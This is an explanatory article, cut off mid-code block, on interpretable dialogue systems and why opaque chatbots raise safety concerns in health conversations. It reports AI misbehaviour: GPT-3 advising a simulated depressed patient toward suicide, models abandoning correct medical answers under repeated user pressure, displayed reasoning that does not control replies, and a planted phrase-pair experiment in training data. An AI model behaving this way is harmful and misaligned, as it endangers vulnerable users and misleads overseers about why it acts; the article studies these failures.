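# Interpretable Dialogue Systems: Why Opaque Conversation Models Raise Safety Concerns and Which Methods Have Been Tried

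## How dialogue systems produce a reply, and what it means to understand one

A dialogue system is a computer program that takes the conversation so far and produces the next reply. Examples include phone assistants, customer-service bots and general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Early systems used rules and forms that programmers wrote and could read. Most current ones are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can read those numbers and see why the system gave a particular reply. Researchers who work on interpretable dialogue systems try to make replies understandable, either by building systems in which a step on the way to the reply is readable or by analysing finished systems from outside. Both approaches give a person something to read, such as a state, a plan, a chain of facts or a paragraph of reasoning. Whether that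 readable part determines the reply or only accompanies it matters a good deal when the conversation is about medication or self-harm.

### The pipeline and the end-to-end model

The older design is a pipeline, which Ni, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems*, divide into four modules. One module interprets the user's message: it classifies the topic and the intent and picks out details such as a place or a time. The next updates the dialogue state, an explicit record of what the system takes the user to have said or wanted so far. A policy then chooses a dialogue act, a label for what the next utterance will do, such as asking for a missing detail or recommending something. The last module puts the act into words. With $u_t$ for the user's latest message, $s_t$ for the state, $a_t$ for the act and $r_t$ for the reply, the design comes to

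$$s_t = \text{track}(s_{t-1}, u_t), \qquad a_t = \text{policy}(s_t), \qquad r_t = \text{word}(a_t).$$

In this strict form the conversation can reach the reply only by way of the state and the act. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace the form-filling approach back to GUS, a travel-planning program of 1977, and forward to assistants such as Apple's Siri. It has well-known costs. A misread intent in the first module carries through to the reply, and people have to label intents and states by hand for every new subject area, as Bolshinsky, Kupiec and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?*

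An end-to-end model replaces the whole chain with one trained network. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, describe it as a single system that does all the modules' work at once and trains on a single objective, a comparison between its text and the correct reply. Formally, the network learns the probability of a reply $r$ given a conversation $c$, as a product of next-word probabilities:

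$$p(r \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

Here $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the words of the reply (or, more precisely, tokens, which may be pieces of words). Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the replies in its data. In use, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The formula has no term for a state or an act, so if the network computes anything like them, it does so as part of computing each factor.

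Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, applied this approach with almost no hand-written structure. Their recurrent network read a message one token at a time, updated a list of numbers after each token, and generated the reply from that list. After training on helpdesk chats, it guided a user through troubleshooting a remote-access connection. After training on 62 million sentences of film subtitles, it could hold a simple conversation, but it answered "lawyer" to one question about its job and "doctor" to the next. Later models were much larger and replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, in which each new token draws directly on all the earlier ones. GPT-3 could perform a new task from a few examples, and ChatGPT and its successors were further trained to follow instructions. All of these models still compute the probability of a reply as a product of next-word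 probabilities.

Some of the pipeline's structure has since returned in systems built around these models. When a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Boston, a current model can emit a function call, a structured line that names an action and its parameters. Bolshinsky and colleagues liken this to the intent and details that a pipeline would have extracted. *PsyProbe* (2026), a counselling system, selects speech acts and then writes a plan for each one, with a therapeutic goal, points to cover and hints on style, before it generates the reply. Pipeline and end-to-end are therefore better understood as two ways of producing a reply than as old and new kinds of system, and one product may use both.

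### One exchange through both designs

Jurafsky and Martin reprint a short exchange that shows the difference. A user wants a cheaper restaurant, the system asks what kind and where, and the user asks for Thai food somewhere downtown.

In the pipeline, the state after that answer is `price=cheap, food=Thai, area=centre`. Unlike the last message alone, the state shows that the system has kept the price from the earlier turn and has taken "downtown" to mean `centre`. The policy looks up a match and chooses an act such as `inform(name=The House, price=cheap, food=Thai)`, which the wording module turns into "The House serves cheap Thai food". If the system had instead recommended a place in the north of the city, someone could check the state to find the fault. If the state held `area=north`, the fault was in interpretation, and if it held `area=centre`, the fault came later, in the lookup or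 the policy. They could also overwrite the wrong value and run the remaining steps again.

An end-to-end model receives the same utterances as one stretch of text. It outputs a long list of probabilities for the opening token, then another list for the next token, and so on until the sentence ends. A person with access to the model can inspect the input, every one of those probabilities, the network's trained numbers and its activations (the numbers it computes internally while it processes the text). In Vinyals and Le's subtitle model, each of the two layers had 4,096 memory cells, and anyone running it could print their contents, but no cell is labelled `area`. If this model recommends a place in the north, a reader can learn from the probabilities only that "north" was a likely word at that point. The network may well compute something equivalent to `area=centre`, but finding it takes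 a separate method, and so does showing that the reply depends on it.

### Interpretability, transparency, explanation, faithfulness

The central terms have no settled meanings. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term, and argued that it covers several different ideas. He sorted these into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works. A post-hoc explanation is a further account of a decision, such as a sentence of justification or a similar past case, and need not reveal how the model works.

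Lipton distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could step through the entire calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has a plain meaning. Its learning algorithm is transparent if someone can prove how training will behave. The restaurant pipeline is decomposable at the level of states and acts, even though the module that fills in the state may be a neural network. Lipton also warned against treating whole families of models as inherently readable, since a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

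Others define these terms differently. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses transparency to mean "what happened" in a system, explainability to mean "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability to mean "why" it did so and what the output means to the user. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI chatbots in mental-health support, notes that some writers equate interpretability with transparency or with explainability. One common definition it cites is the "degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision". For a dialogue system, it makes sense to add prediction, so that a person who understands why the system gave a reply should also have a fair idea of what it will say to a slightly different message. Transparency is best kept for Lipton's narrower sense, a mechanism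 that a person can follow.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. They imagine a system that highlights words in its input as the supposed grounds for each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because highlighted content words accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer.

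Asking readers whether an explanation seems right cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also conclude that a claim that a system is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. This applies to a dialogue system that neatly displays its states and plans on screen. They think perfect faithfulness is impossible because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They instead want to measure how faithful an explanation is, which may vary across models, tasks and kinds of input.

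### Developers, professionals and users

NIST advises tailoring descriptions of a system to the reader's role, knowledge and skill. For dialogue systems at least three readers need separate treatment.

A developer who has to repair the system wants to know which component went wrong and whether the same fault will recur on other inputs. She can follow technical explanations, so it helps to show her a wrong value in the dialogue state, and a graph of activations may help too. According to *Towards Explainable and Safe Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Sarkar, Gaur and colleagues, 2023), most explanations in deployed systems serve developers.

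A professional who oversees the system, such as a clinician, needs to see whether the grounds for a reply are sound by the standards of the field, and to be able to overrule them. Such a professional has less need to know where a bug is. Sarkar and colleagues ask for explanations with traceable links to real-world entities and definitions. For example, an explanation could link a chatbot's follow-up question to an item on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. They propose this for users, but a clinician is best placed to check such a link.

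The user has to decide whether to act on a reply, perhaps within seconds or while in distress. Pendse and colleagues cite evidence that acute distress makes people more likely to accept new information as fact and to treat it as an instruction, especially when it seems to come from an authority. They worry that showing such a user more material, including the model's written reasoning, could make a reply look better founded than it is and so make the user less cautious. This user may need only a short explanation of what the advice is based on and what the system is not competent to answer. How users respond to explanations is a question for user studies.

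These needs differ, but all three readers are misled if what they read had no influence on the reply. The developer repairs the wrong component, the clinician approves a plan that the system did not follow, and the user trusts a reason that the system did not use.

### The intervention test

Researchers can test whether the act a system displays affects its reply by changing that act. Suppose a user writes that she has slept three hours a night since changing her tablets. The system displays "act: ask a question" and asks when she changed them. This agreement proves little, because the conversation could have produced the display and the reply independently. A researcher therefore changes the display by hand to "act: advise", leaves the conversation as it was, and generates the reply again. If the new reply suggests that she call whoever prescribed the tablets, the act made a difference.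 If it still asks a question, the display did not determine the reply.

The two designs give different reasons to expect a pass. In the strict pipeline the wording module receives the act and nothing else, so a changed act must change the reply unless that module is broken. A language model that writes an act and then a reply works differently. It produces the pair with probability

$$p(a \mid c)\; p(r \mid c, a),$$

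and the $c$ in the second factor is the trouble. The conversation is still in view when the model writes the reply, so the reply can come straight from the conversation and bypass the act.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applied the same idea to models that predict named concepts from an input, then predict the target from those concepts. A person can replace a predicted concept with its true value and have the model recompute its answer. Models with similar accuracy responded quite differently to such corrections, so accuracy did not predict how well intervention would work.

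Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran the test on twelve language models. They chose four tasks in which a definite rule determines the answer from a readable intermediate structure. In one, the model fills in a true-or-false rubric for a chemistry answer and then gives a score, so flipping a rubric entry implies exactly one new score. They measured how often a model's answer matched its own structure, and then how often it matched both before and after an edit. On three of the four tasks, the second rate was on average about 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the first. Larger model size did not reliably close this gap. When tracing a short computer program, the largest model gave an answer that matched its own trace 74% of the time, but its answers matched both before and after an edit only 16% of the time, presumably because it could work out the result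 directly from the program.

Edits that introduced an error changed the answer more reliably than edits that corrected one, which is a problem for oversight because a clinician would be there to correct errors. Telling the models to treat the edited structure as authoritative helped only inconsistently. When the model instead had to pass its structure to an external program that computed the answer, the gap shrank to under three points in most cases. Some of the original failures were therefore execution errors, such as adding up a rubric wrongly, while in others the model bypassed the structure, as it did with the program traces. Like the strict pipeline, this fix works because the component that produces the answer receives only the readable part.

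These were open models of moderate capability, with the built-in reasoning mode switched off in the Qwen family, and none of the tasks was a conversation, so the percentages cannot be assumed to hold for a current chatbot. The gap between agreement and control does still apply, and it has already appeared in counselling research. In *MOCC-R1*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write down the client's state, then a counselling principle and a planned action, then the reply. When training rewarded only the quality of the outcome, 43% of these chains were inconsistent, meaning that the plan did not fit the client as described or the reply did not carry out the plan. Adding a reward for consistency reduced this to 12%. Zheng and colleagues say that this large improvement in agreement does not establish that the written plan causes the reply, which nobody had tested by editing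 a plan.

The test is also harder to score in conversation than in rubric grading. Many different replies count as advice, so someone has to judge what each reply does. Systems usually pick their words partly at random, so one trial is weak evidence, and the result is a rate over repeated trials. A pass is also evidence only about the part that was edited. For example, "act: advise" may reliably produce advice without showing why the system gave that particular advice.

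Designers can make parts of a dialogue system readable at several points. They can write the states, the dialogue flow or the whole program explicitly. They can have a model choose a labelled dialogue act before it words the reply, or let it learn its own codes for acts without human labels. They can tie the content of a reply to a path through a graph of facts or to a passage in a source text, or have the model write out its reasoning first. If a model is already built and opaque, an analyst can add an explanation produced outside it, or read and change its activations. Researchers have to test whether the people given this information understand the system better or merely trust it more.

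## Why opacity is a safety problem in critical conversations

The safety case for interpretability rests on conversations in which a single bad reply can injure someone, rather than on low-stakes tasks such as recommending a restaurant. Henderson and colleagues made an early version of this case in 2017. They count a behaviour as safe if it has no offensive or harmful effects on the people in the conversation, and they are concerned with accidents, meaning harm caused by poor design.

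Henderson and colleagues name three conditions for safety. Developers need some guarantee of how the trained system will perform. They need to train it towards a proper objective, which is easy to specify for booking a table but hard for open conversation. They also need interpretability, so that if a system says something harmful, someone can find out why and intervene. Henderson and colleagues have health, emotional wellbeing and driving in mind. A chatbot that helps people manage diabetes has to be accurate and deliver bad news considerately. Woebot, a mental-health chatbot, talks to people who may be hurt by an ordinary question. In a car, even a correct instruction such as "sharp left" can be dangerous at high speed.

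In *The five Is*, Wahde and Virgolin (2021) argue that networks such as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, perform impressively on average but occasionally fail spectacularly, and that these failures are nearly impossible to foresee. They add that explanations of such models generally cover individual cases after the event and do not predict the next failure. They also argue that the training data are too large for anyone to check properly.

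Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In some conversations a single bad reply can cause serious harm.
2. End-to-end models occasionally give such replies, even when their average performance is good.
3. Nobody can find these failures in advance by inspecting the model's numbers or reading through its training data.
4. Testing covers only some of the conversations that a system will have, so it can miss them too.
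5. After a harmful reply, nobody can read its cause off the model, so a repair may leave the fault in place.

If all this is right, the people who deploy an opaque system cannot tell how often it will do serious harm or whether a fix has worked. An interpretable system would be safer only if the part people can read determines the reply rather than merely accompanying it.

### Training data, Tay and the GPT-3 test

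Experiments by Henderson and colleagues suggest why checking training data is hard. They ran a hate-speech classifier over several collections of conversations that researchers commonly used for training. It flagged 0.63% of the Twitter messages and 2.38% of the messages from political discussions on Reddit, or nearly half a million Reddit messages. The classifier also made mistakes, such as flagging talk of "killing" a computer process in a collection of technical-support chats.

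In another experiment, they planted ten secret pairs of phrases among 10,000 ordinary exchanges. When they gave the trained model the first phrase of a pair, it returned the second with nearly 100% accuracy, at least when the phrases were unlike the rest of the data. So a thousandth of the training data can determine a reply word for word, and someone who checks only a sample could easily miss it.

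Microsoft's Tay is the best-known example of a chatbot that failed because of bad data. Microsoft released it in 2016 and let it learn from conversations with thousands of users. Wahde and Virgolin recount that nobody controlled the quality of those conversations, and within a few hours Tay was producing racist and sexist messages. Microsoft shut it down permanently. Tay shows the harm unchecked data can do, but it is weaker evidence that opacity is dangerous. Henderson and colleagues trace the slurs to the content Tay learned from, and nobody had to look inside the model to work that out. A simple program that stored and repeated its users' sentences would have had the same problem.

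The other case in *The five Is* comes from a news report. Someone testing GPT-3 as support for people with mental-health problems posed as a depressed patient, and the system advised suicide. One reply is not enough to tell how often this would happen, and GPT-3 lacked the instruction-following training that ChatGPT later received. The test was useful because it exposed the fault with a simulated patient. But it did not show which other conversations would lead to the same advice, and the testers could not find that out by inspecting the model.

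### Variation, foresight and causes

Critics of opaque chatbots complain that nobody can foresee a failure by inspecting the system or find its cause afterwards. They often conflate these two complaints with a third, that replies vary, which does not concern opacity.

Readability and predictability are separate properties. If the designer of a strict pipeline has the wording module choose at random among ten templates, the system's exact words become unpredictable, but every step stays readable. A language model that always selects the most probable next token gives the same reply to the same conversation every time, apart from small numerical differences between machines, but it is still opaque.

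Such a model may still respond very differently to two messages that mean the same thing. Because the model is opaque, a person who inspects it cannot tell which rewordings will change the reply.

A developer can sometimes find a fault in a readable system before it has answered any questions. Wahde and Virgolin print a short program meant to find the second-largest city in France. As printed, it sorts all French cities by population in ascending order and takes the second, so it would return the second-smallest city. A careful reader can see this, and can also see that the fault will affect every other country and that reversing the sort will fix it. If an end-to-end model gave the same wrong answer, a developer would know only that this answer was wrong, and would have to try other countries to find out how far the fault extends.

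An investigator can learn something about what caused an opaque model's reply, as Tay shows. She can change one detail of the conversation, generate the reply again several times, and see whether that detail mattered. But she still does not know what the network did with it, so she has little basis for saying which other inputs would have the same effect.

### What the experiments measure

Henderson and colleagues measured sensitivity to wording in two models, one trained on Reddit discussions of films and one on politics. For each of 20 sentences per model, they made six paraphrases and 1,000 misspelt versions with one character removed, replaced or added. They then scored how similar each altered input was to the original, and how similar the two replies were, with 1 as the maximum. For the film model, misspelt inputs scored 0.93 on average and the replies to them 0.67. Paraphrases scored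 0.84 and their replies 0.64. When the input was "Inside Out is really funny", the model replied that it could not stop laughing. When the second "i" was missing from "Inside", it replied that it had not really found the film funny. The politics model's replies changed less. These models are now of historical interest, but the experiment separates a change in wording from a change in meaning, which later work on health advice does not always do.

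Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, tested much newer systems. They submitted each of 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical website three times to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, both through ChatGPT and through the programming interface (API) that researchers normally use. Every session was new and had no stored memory. They listed the clinical concepts that each reply added to the question, such as diagnoses, tests and referrals. They measured the overlap between two replies as the number of concepts they share divided by the number that appear in either.

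For GPT-5.3, repeated runs through the same route overlapped by 0.65 on average, and runs through different routes by 0.62. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 0.62 and 0.59. Most of the variation in clinical content therefore appeared even when the same question went to the same system through the same route. This variation is not necessarily dangerous, since two good doctors might also mention different tests, and the overlap does not measure whether the advice was correct.

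Whether the user reached the model through ChatGPT or the API made more difference to the form of the reply. GPT-5.3 invited the user to continue in 98% of ChatGPT replies and 71% of API replies, while GPT-5.4 did so in 67% of ChatGPT replies and 99% of API replies.

Some of the opacity in this study comes from the instructions and other settings that ChatGPT adds around the model. OpenAI does not fully document these, so outsiders cannot reproduce what a patient sees. Pu and colleagues mention a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT adapted its health replies to a user's religious identity and did not recommend immediate care when the user had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. An investigator would want to rerun that conversation with the religious identity removed. This comparison requires no understanding of the neural network, but outside researchers cannot make it because the standard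 channels do not let them recreate this kind of customisation.

A conversation also gives a system repeated chances to go wrong. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on multiple-choice questions from two collections of medical exam questions and a set of published clinical cases. They first offered the correct answer alongside one wrong answer. If the model chose correctly, they proposed another wrong answer at each further turn and asked whether it wanted to keep its answer or switch. The score after a given number of turns is the share of questions on which the model has chosen correctly at every turn so far. Even a small chance of switching at each turn therefore compounds. For example, if a model has an independent 95% chance of keeping the correct answer at each turn, it has about a 60% chance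 of keeping it for ten turns.

On MedQA, a set of questions based on the US medical licensing exam, average accuracy fell from 57.4% when all the options were shown at once to 41.0% when they were spread over several turns. The largest Qwen 3 model in the study fell from 70.2% to 5.9%, while GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, fell only from 90.5% to 89.8%. GPT-5.2 did less well when every option was wrong and it had to keep answering "none of the above". It kept giving that answer to the end on 69.5% of the MedQA questions and 49.0% of the clinical cases.

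Guo and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings teaches models to agree with users. They recorded only the models' answers, so they could describe the behaviour accurately but not establish its cause. The models chose among fixed options without writing out their reasoning. In real conversations, models can fail in other ways, such as drifting from their persona over a long exchange with a distressed user.

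Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs with real users in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

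When given a scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than these participants, and did about as well on the course of action.

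The study ran in late 2024 on models that are now old, and it measures failed interaction, not opacity. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. A fully interpretable model would have lacked the rest too. Displaying the dialogue state might help a little, because a user who saw "headache, gradual onset" could correct it to "sudden", but the study did not test this. In many other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the user left it out of the final answer.

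In a pair of conversations more relevant to opacity, two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care. The small difference in wording or the random choice of tokens may have led to the different advice, but it is impossible to tell which from the transcripts alone.

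### Clinicians are opaque too

Nobody can read a doctor's neurons, and a doctor who explains a decision may be constructing the reasons afterwards. Doctors also disagree with each other. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 137 primary-care physicians surveyed in 2017. Both groups rated how important it was to raise each of about a dozen preventive services, such as screening or advice on diet, with two imaginary patients in a long or a short visit. On a five-point scale, the physicians' ratings had a typical standard deviation between 0.77 and 1.39 points, depending on the scenario, compared with 0.40 to 0.55 for the models.

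The comparison is uneven because the physicians were 137 different people, while each model answered as 137 invented physicians of varying age, sex and type of practice. The figures do not show whether the same doctor would answer differently on two days, which would be the fair comparison with repeated runs of a model.

Although the models' advice had a narrower spread, it was not better across the board. In short visits, 38% of the physicians gave high ratings to the advice on diet, exercise and weight that divided them, compared with 8.8% for the models. The models consistently neglected this advice despite its high expected benefit. Several models did better than the physicians on another measure, because the services these models favoured added more expected years of life per service.

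The comparison with doctors is a good reply to the demand that a machine be fully explained before it advises patients, but it is less convincing against the more modest demand for some ability to predict and trace faults. People know a lot about how doctors fail because they share a doctor's psychology and know something about her training. She may be tired, or may not have seen a rare disease since medical school. Nothing in ordinary experience would lead people to expect a missing letter to reverse an opinion. A doctor's mistake also usually affects only her own patients, while a fault in a widely used model can recur in every conversation that triggers it.

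Investigators can also restore a conversation with a model exactly as it was, change one entry in the dialogue state and generate the reply again, which they cannot do with a doctor. Where this takes little effort and works, there is little reason to settle for understanding a model only as well as people understand each other.

### Whether testing can replace understanding

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that has passed enough tests may not need an explanation. Statistics gives some idea of how many tests that would take. Suppose that testers run $n$ independent conversations and find no harmful reply. If the true rate of harmful replies is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

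$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If three million conversations contained no harmful replies, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful replies is no higher than about one in a million conversations. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day could still produce about ten harmful replies each day.

Programs can generate and score conversations in large numbers, but the calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Bean and colleagues cast doubt on this assumption when they repeated their experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients chose the right course of action in 57.3% of conversations, compared with 43.0% for the human participants overall. Their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard, and for naming conditions there was no relationship.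 Exam questions predicted people's results no better. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions while the people using it scored below 20%.

The format of a test can affect how well models do, even without human users. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, gave eight models the same travel problems both as isolated tasks and as the latest question in a conversation with a travel assistant. One problem was to find the last train that would arrive before sunset. The models did consistently worse inside the conversation, and the researchers attribute most of the gap to the conversation having several turns.

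Someone also has to recognise a harmful reply. Henderson and colleagues thought absolute guarantees of safety most likely impossible and suggested a conditional one. Developers would train a second model to detect unsafe replies, then put an upper bound on the probability that the dialogue system produces a reply which this detector flags. In general,

$$P(\text{harmful}) \le P(\text{flagged}) + P(\text{harmful but not flagged}),$$

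and the guarantee limits only the first term on the right. If the detector has never learned to recognise some kind of bad advice, the guarantee is silent about it.

Finally, the tested system has to be the one that patients use. Pu and colleagues found differences between ChatGPT and the API even with settings matched as closely as they could, and several of those differences reversed from one model version to the next. Results for one version may be out of date once the next is released.

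These are reasons to test better, with real users and the real product, and inspection can't replace that testing. Inspecting a model's internals would not have revealed that patients leave out symptoms. A readable plan also needs an intervention test. Understanding the model helps most with rare conversations that nobody thought to test. It also helps with repair, because a developer who knows the cause of a fault can predict which other conversations the fix should change, and then check them.

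An interpretable system that gives worse advice in ordinary conversations might do more harm overall than the opaque one it replaces. Wahde and Virgolin saw no fundamental reason why interpretable systems should perform worse, and called for research on the question. However, they wrote before ChatGPT appeared, and interpretable systems now have much stronger competitors to match.

### What the law requires

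Wahde and Virgolin expected the law to favour transparent systems, but the EU and US rules on health chatbots introduced since then mainly require disclosure and emergency procedures. They rarely require an explanation of why a chatbot gave a particular reply.

In the EU, the AI Act requires providers to ensure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Such transparency duties generally apply from 2 August 2026, and *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the July 2026 amendments left that date largely unchanged. The Act sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which can include AI in medical devices. As adopted in 2024, its Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, which would help a hospital more directly than a patient. This requirement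 does not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline lists a start date of 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Much of the legislative activity in the US is in the states. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares laws on chatbots that keep up a relationship with their users. All twelve require disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, and a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help. Several also forbid chatbots to present themselves as mental-health professionals. The duties that all twelve laws share do not include explaining a chatbot's replies. Three of the laws were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Some states have gone further and banned therapy chatbots, whether or not anyone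 can interpret them. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

The US rule closest to an interpretability requirement concerns software for clinicians. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on when decision-support software counts as a medical device. To stay outside device regulation, the software must, among other criteria, let clinicians independently review the basis of a recommendation. The National Law Review reports that outputs should include patient-specific context for this purpose. The FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is, since a clinician in a hurry has little time for review. The guidance does not definitively address generative AI, according to another National Law Review article, and many manufacturers present their products as "general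 wellness" tools to avoid device regulation.

A clinician who can review the basis for a software recommendation may still not know what produced it. For example, a guideline and a blood test may fully support the recommendation even if the software used neither.

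## Explicit states, dialogue flows and programs

A clinician can tell what produced a recommendation if the system makes its decision in a readable form and builds the reply from that form alone. Designers have tried to do this with explicit states, flowcharts and short programs. Wahde and Virgolin consider black-box models unsafe for tasks such as health advice, and they propose five principles for interpretable dialogue systems.

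### The five principles

Interpretability here means building decisions out of readable operations, such as fetching, sorting and comparing. An inherent capability to explain means that each operation includes its own description, so the system can say in plain language what it did. Independent data means keeping facts separate from procedures, so that a museum-guide system can be moved to another museum by replacing its facts. Interactive learning means that the system learns from a person in conversation instead of from huge collections of text. Inquisitiveness means that the system looks for possible generalisations of what it has learned, but stores them only if the person agrees.

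Wahde and Virgolin also divide the work into input, decision and output. A neural network may interpret the user's message as long as it chooses from a list of explicit sentences about what the user wants. If none fits well, the system should tell the user that it may need clarification. A network may also reword the output, provided that the meaning stays the same. The decision step must consist of readable operations. This is stricter than an ordinary pipeline, where the policy that picks the next act can be a neural network.

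### The second-largest city in France

Their example is a program meant to find the second-largest city in France, but it sorts in the wrong direction. Suppose its database holds four French cities, with rounded populations: Paris (2,130,000), Marseille (870,000), Lyon (520,000) and Toulouse (500,000).

| Operation | As printed | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Find all French cities | Paris, Marseille, Lyon, Toulouse | Paris, Marseille, Lyon, Toulouse |
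| Sort by population | `SortAscending`: Toulouse, Lyon, Marseille, Paris | `SortDescending`: Paris, Marseille, Lyon, Toulouse |
| Take element 2 | Lyon | Marseille |
| Give its name | "Lyon" | "Marseille" |

As printed, the program answers Lyon instead of Marseille, and changing one word repairs it.

A test could easily have missed this fault. If the database had only three French cities, the second-smallest would also be the second-largest, and the program would give the right answer. Someone who reads the program can find the fault no matter how many cities the database has.

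The system's own explanation could also help an alert user spot the mistake. Wahde and Virgolin's sample explanation for this program includes the step of sorting the cities in ascending order. The explanation is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense because it describes the operations that actually ran.

But someone has to read the program carefully to find such a fault. The ascending sort also appears in a sample lesson in which a user teaches the program to the system, and it remains in the version that Wahde and Virgolin published in conference proceedings. They, and presumably their reviewers, overlooked a fault in four lines picked to illustrate readability. A program for a hospital would be much longer, so its faults could be easier to miss.

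### DAISY and the misread request

*DAISY* (Wahde and Virgolin, 2022) turned the principles into a working system. In one example, a user teaches it to find the largest city in France by describing the steps in ordinary sentences. DAISY then asks whether it may generalise the procedure to other countries, and does so only if the user agrees. Fifteen kinds of operation were enough for all the tasks in the experiments.

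They tested DAISY on two public collections of requests, one for an in-car assistant and one about hotels, restaurants and sights. They taught it a single request in each of six categories, and added a neural network that matched other phrasings to those requests. They compared it with DF-Net, a neural model trained on many of these dialogues. Precision is the share of the facts in a system's answers that belonged there, and recall is the share of the expected facts that the answers contained.

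| Collection | Measure | DAISY | DF-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-car assistant | Precision | 92.3% | 68.3% |
| In-car assistant | Recall | 32.1% | 57.6% |
| Hotels, restaurants, sights | Precision | 86.5% | 29.6% |
| Hotels, restaurants, sights | Recall | 20.5% | 42.2% |

DAISY's answers seldom contained a wrong fact, but they often lacked facts the user needed, mainly because users made kinds of request it had not learned. On two small test sets limited to the kinds it had learned, its recall was 81.5% and 75.0%, against 73.3% and 85.8% for GPT-3. The comparison with GPT-3 is rough, since DAISY was tested on only the first turn of each conversation and further lessons would have raised its recall.

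One of DAISY's errors matters more for safety. A user asked for an Indian restaurant in the north of the city. The neural network matched this to a request for information about a particular restaurant and mistook the word "restaurant" for the name "Restaurant Alimentum". The program then looked up that restaurant and reported that it served modern European food. Every readable step was correct given its input. When Wahde and Virgolin required exact matches, DAISY replied that it did not understand.

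They suggest that interpretability could make it possible to guarantee that a chatbot for patients with depression never gives a harmful answer, because clinicians could read every decision rule and output and remove the dangerous ones. But the restaurant error shows that the system can still give an approved sentence to the wrong person. A suggestion to try a breathing exercise is harmless in most conversations, but not when the user has just described an overdose and the network has classified the message as stress. Wahde and Virgolin propose asking the user for confirmation whenever the match is weak, which would catch some of these cases, but not those where the network misclassifies a message with high confidence.

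### CoDial: from a flowchart to rules

Changing a taxi booking takes several turns, and the system has to do things in the right order. *CoDial* (Shayanfar, Luo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a dialogue flow, a flowchart in which an expert sets out what the system should ask, do and say. The flowchart is converted into a graph with different types of node, including request nodes that list the details to collect, action nodes that call outside software, and inform nodes that hold the sentences for the user. Conditions on the links between nodes determine which node comes next.

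In the graph for changing a ride, the first node requests the customer's name, the booking number and the desired change. The next node sends these to the booking service. The conversation then moves to a node that confirms the change if the service reports success, or to one that apologises if it reports failure.

A language model then translates the graph into rules in Colang, a language that NVIDIA designed for constraining chatbots. The model that writes the rules is opaque, but the rules are not, and a person can check and edit them before anyone uses the system. When a user sends a message, the finished program goes through this cycle:

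1. It checks for a greeting or anything else that it can answer at any point in the conversation.
2. A language model reads the conversation and fills the slots, which are named blanks such as `ride_id`. If a slot changes, the program clears any earlier results that depended on it.
3. Nested conditions select the next action from the slots and a record of the steps already taken.
4. If no condition produces a reply, a language model chooses one of the allowed actions.

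For the ride change, the conditions in step 3 amount to this:

```
if the name, ride_id or change is missing:
    ask for it
else if the booking service has no request yet:
    send the request
    if it succeeds: confirm
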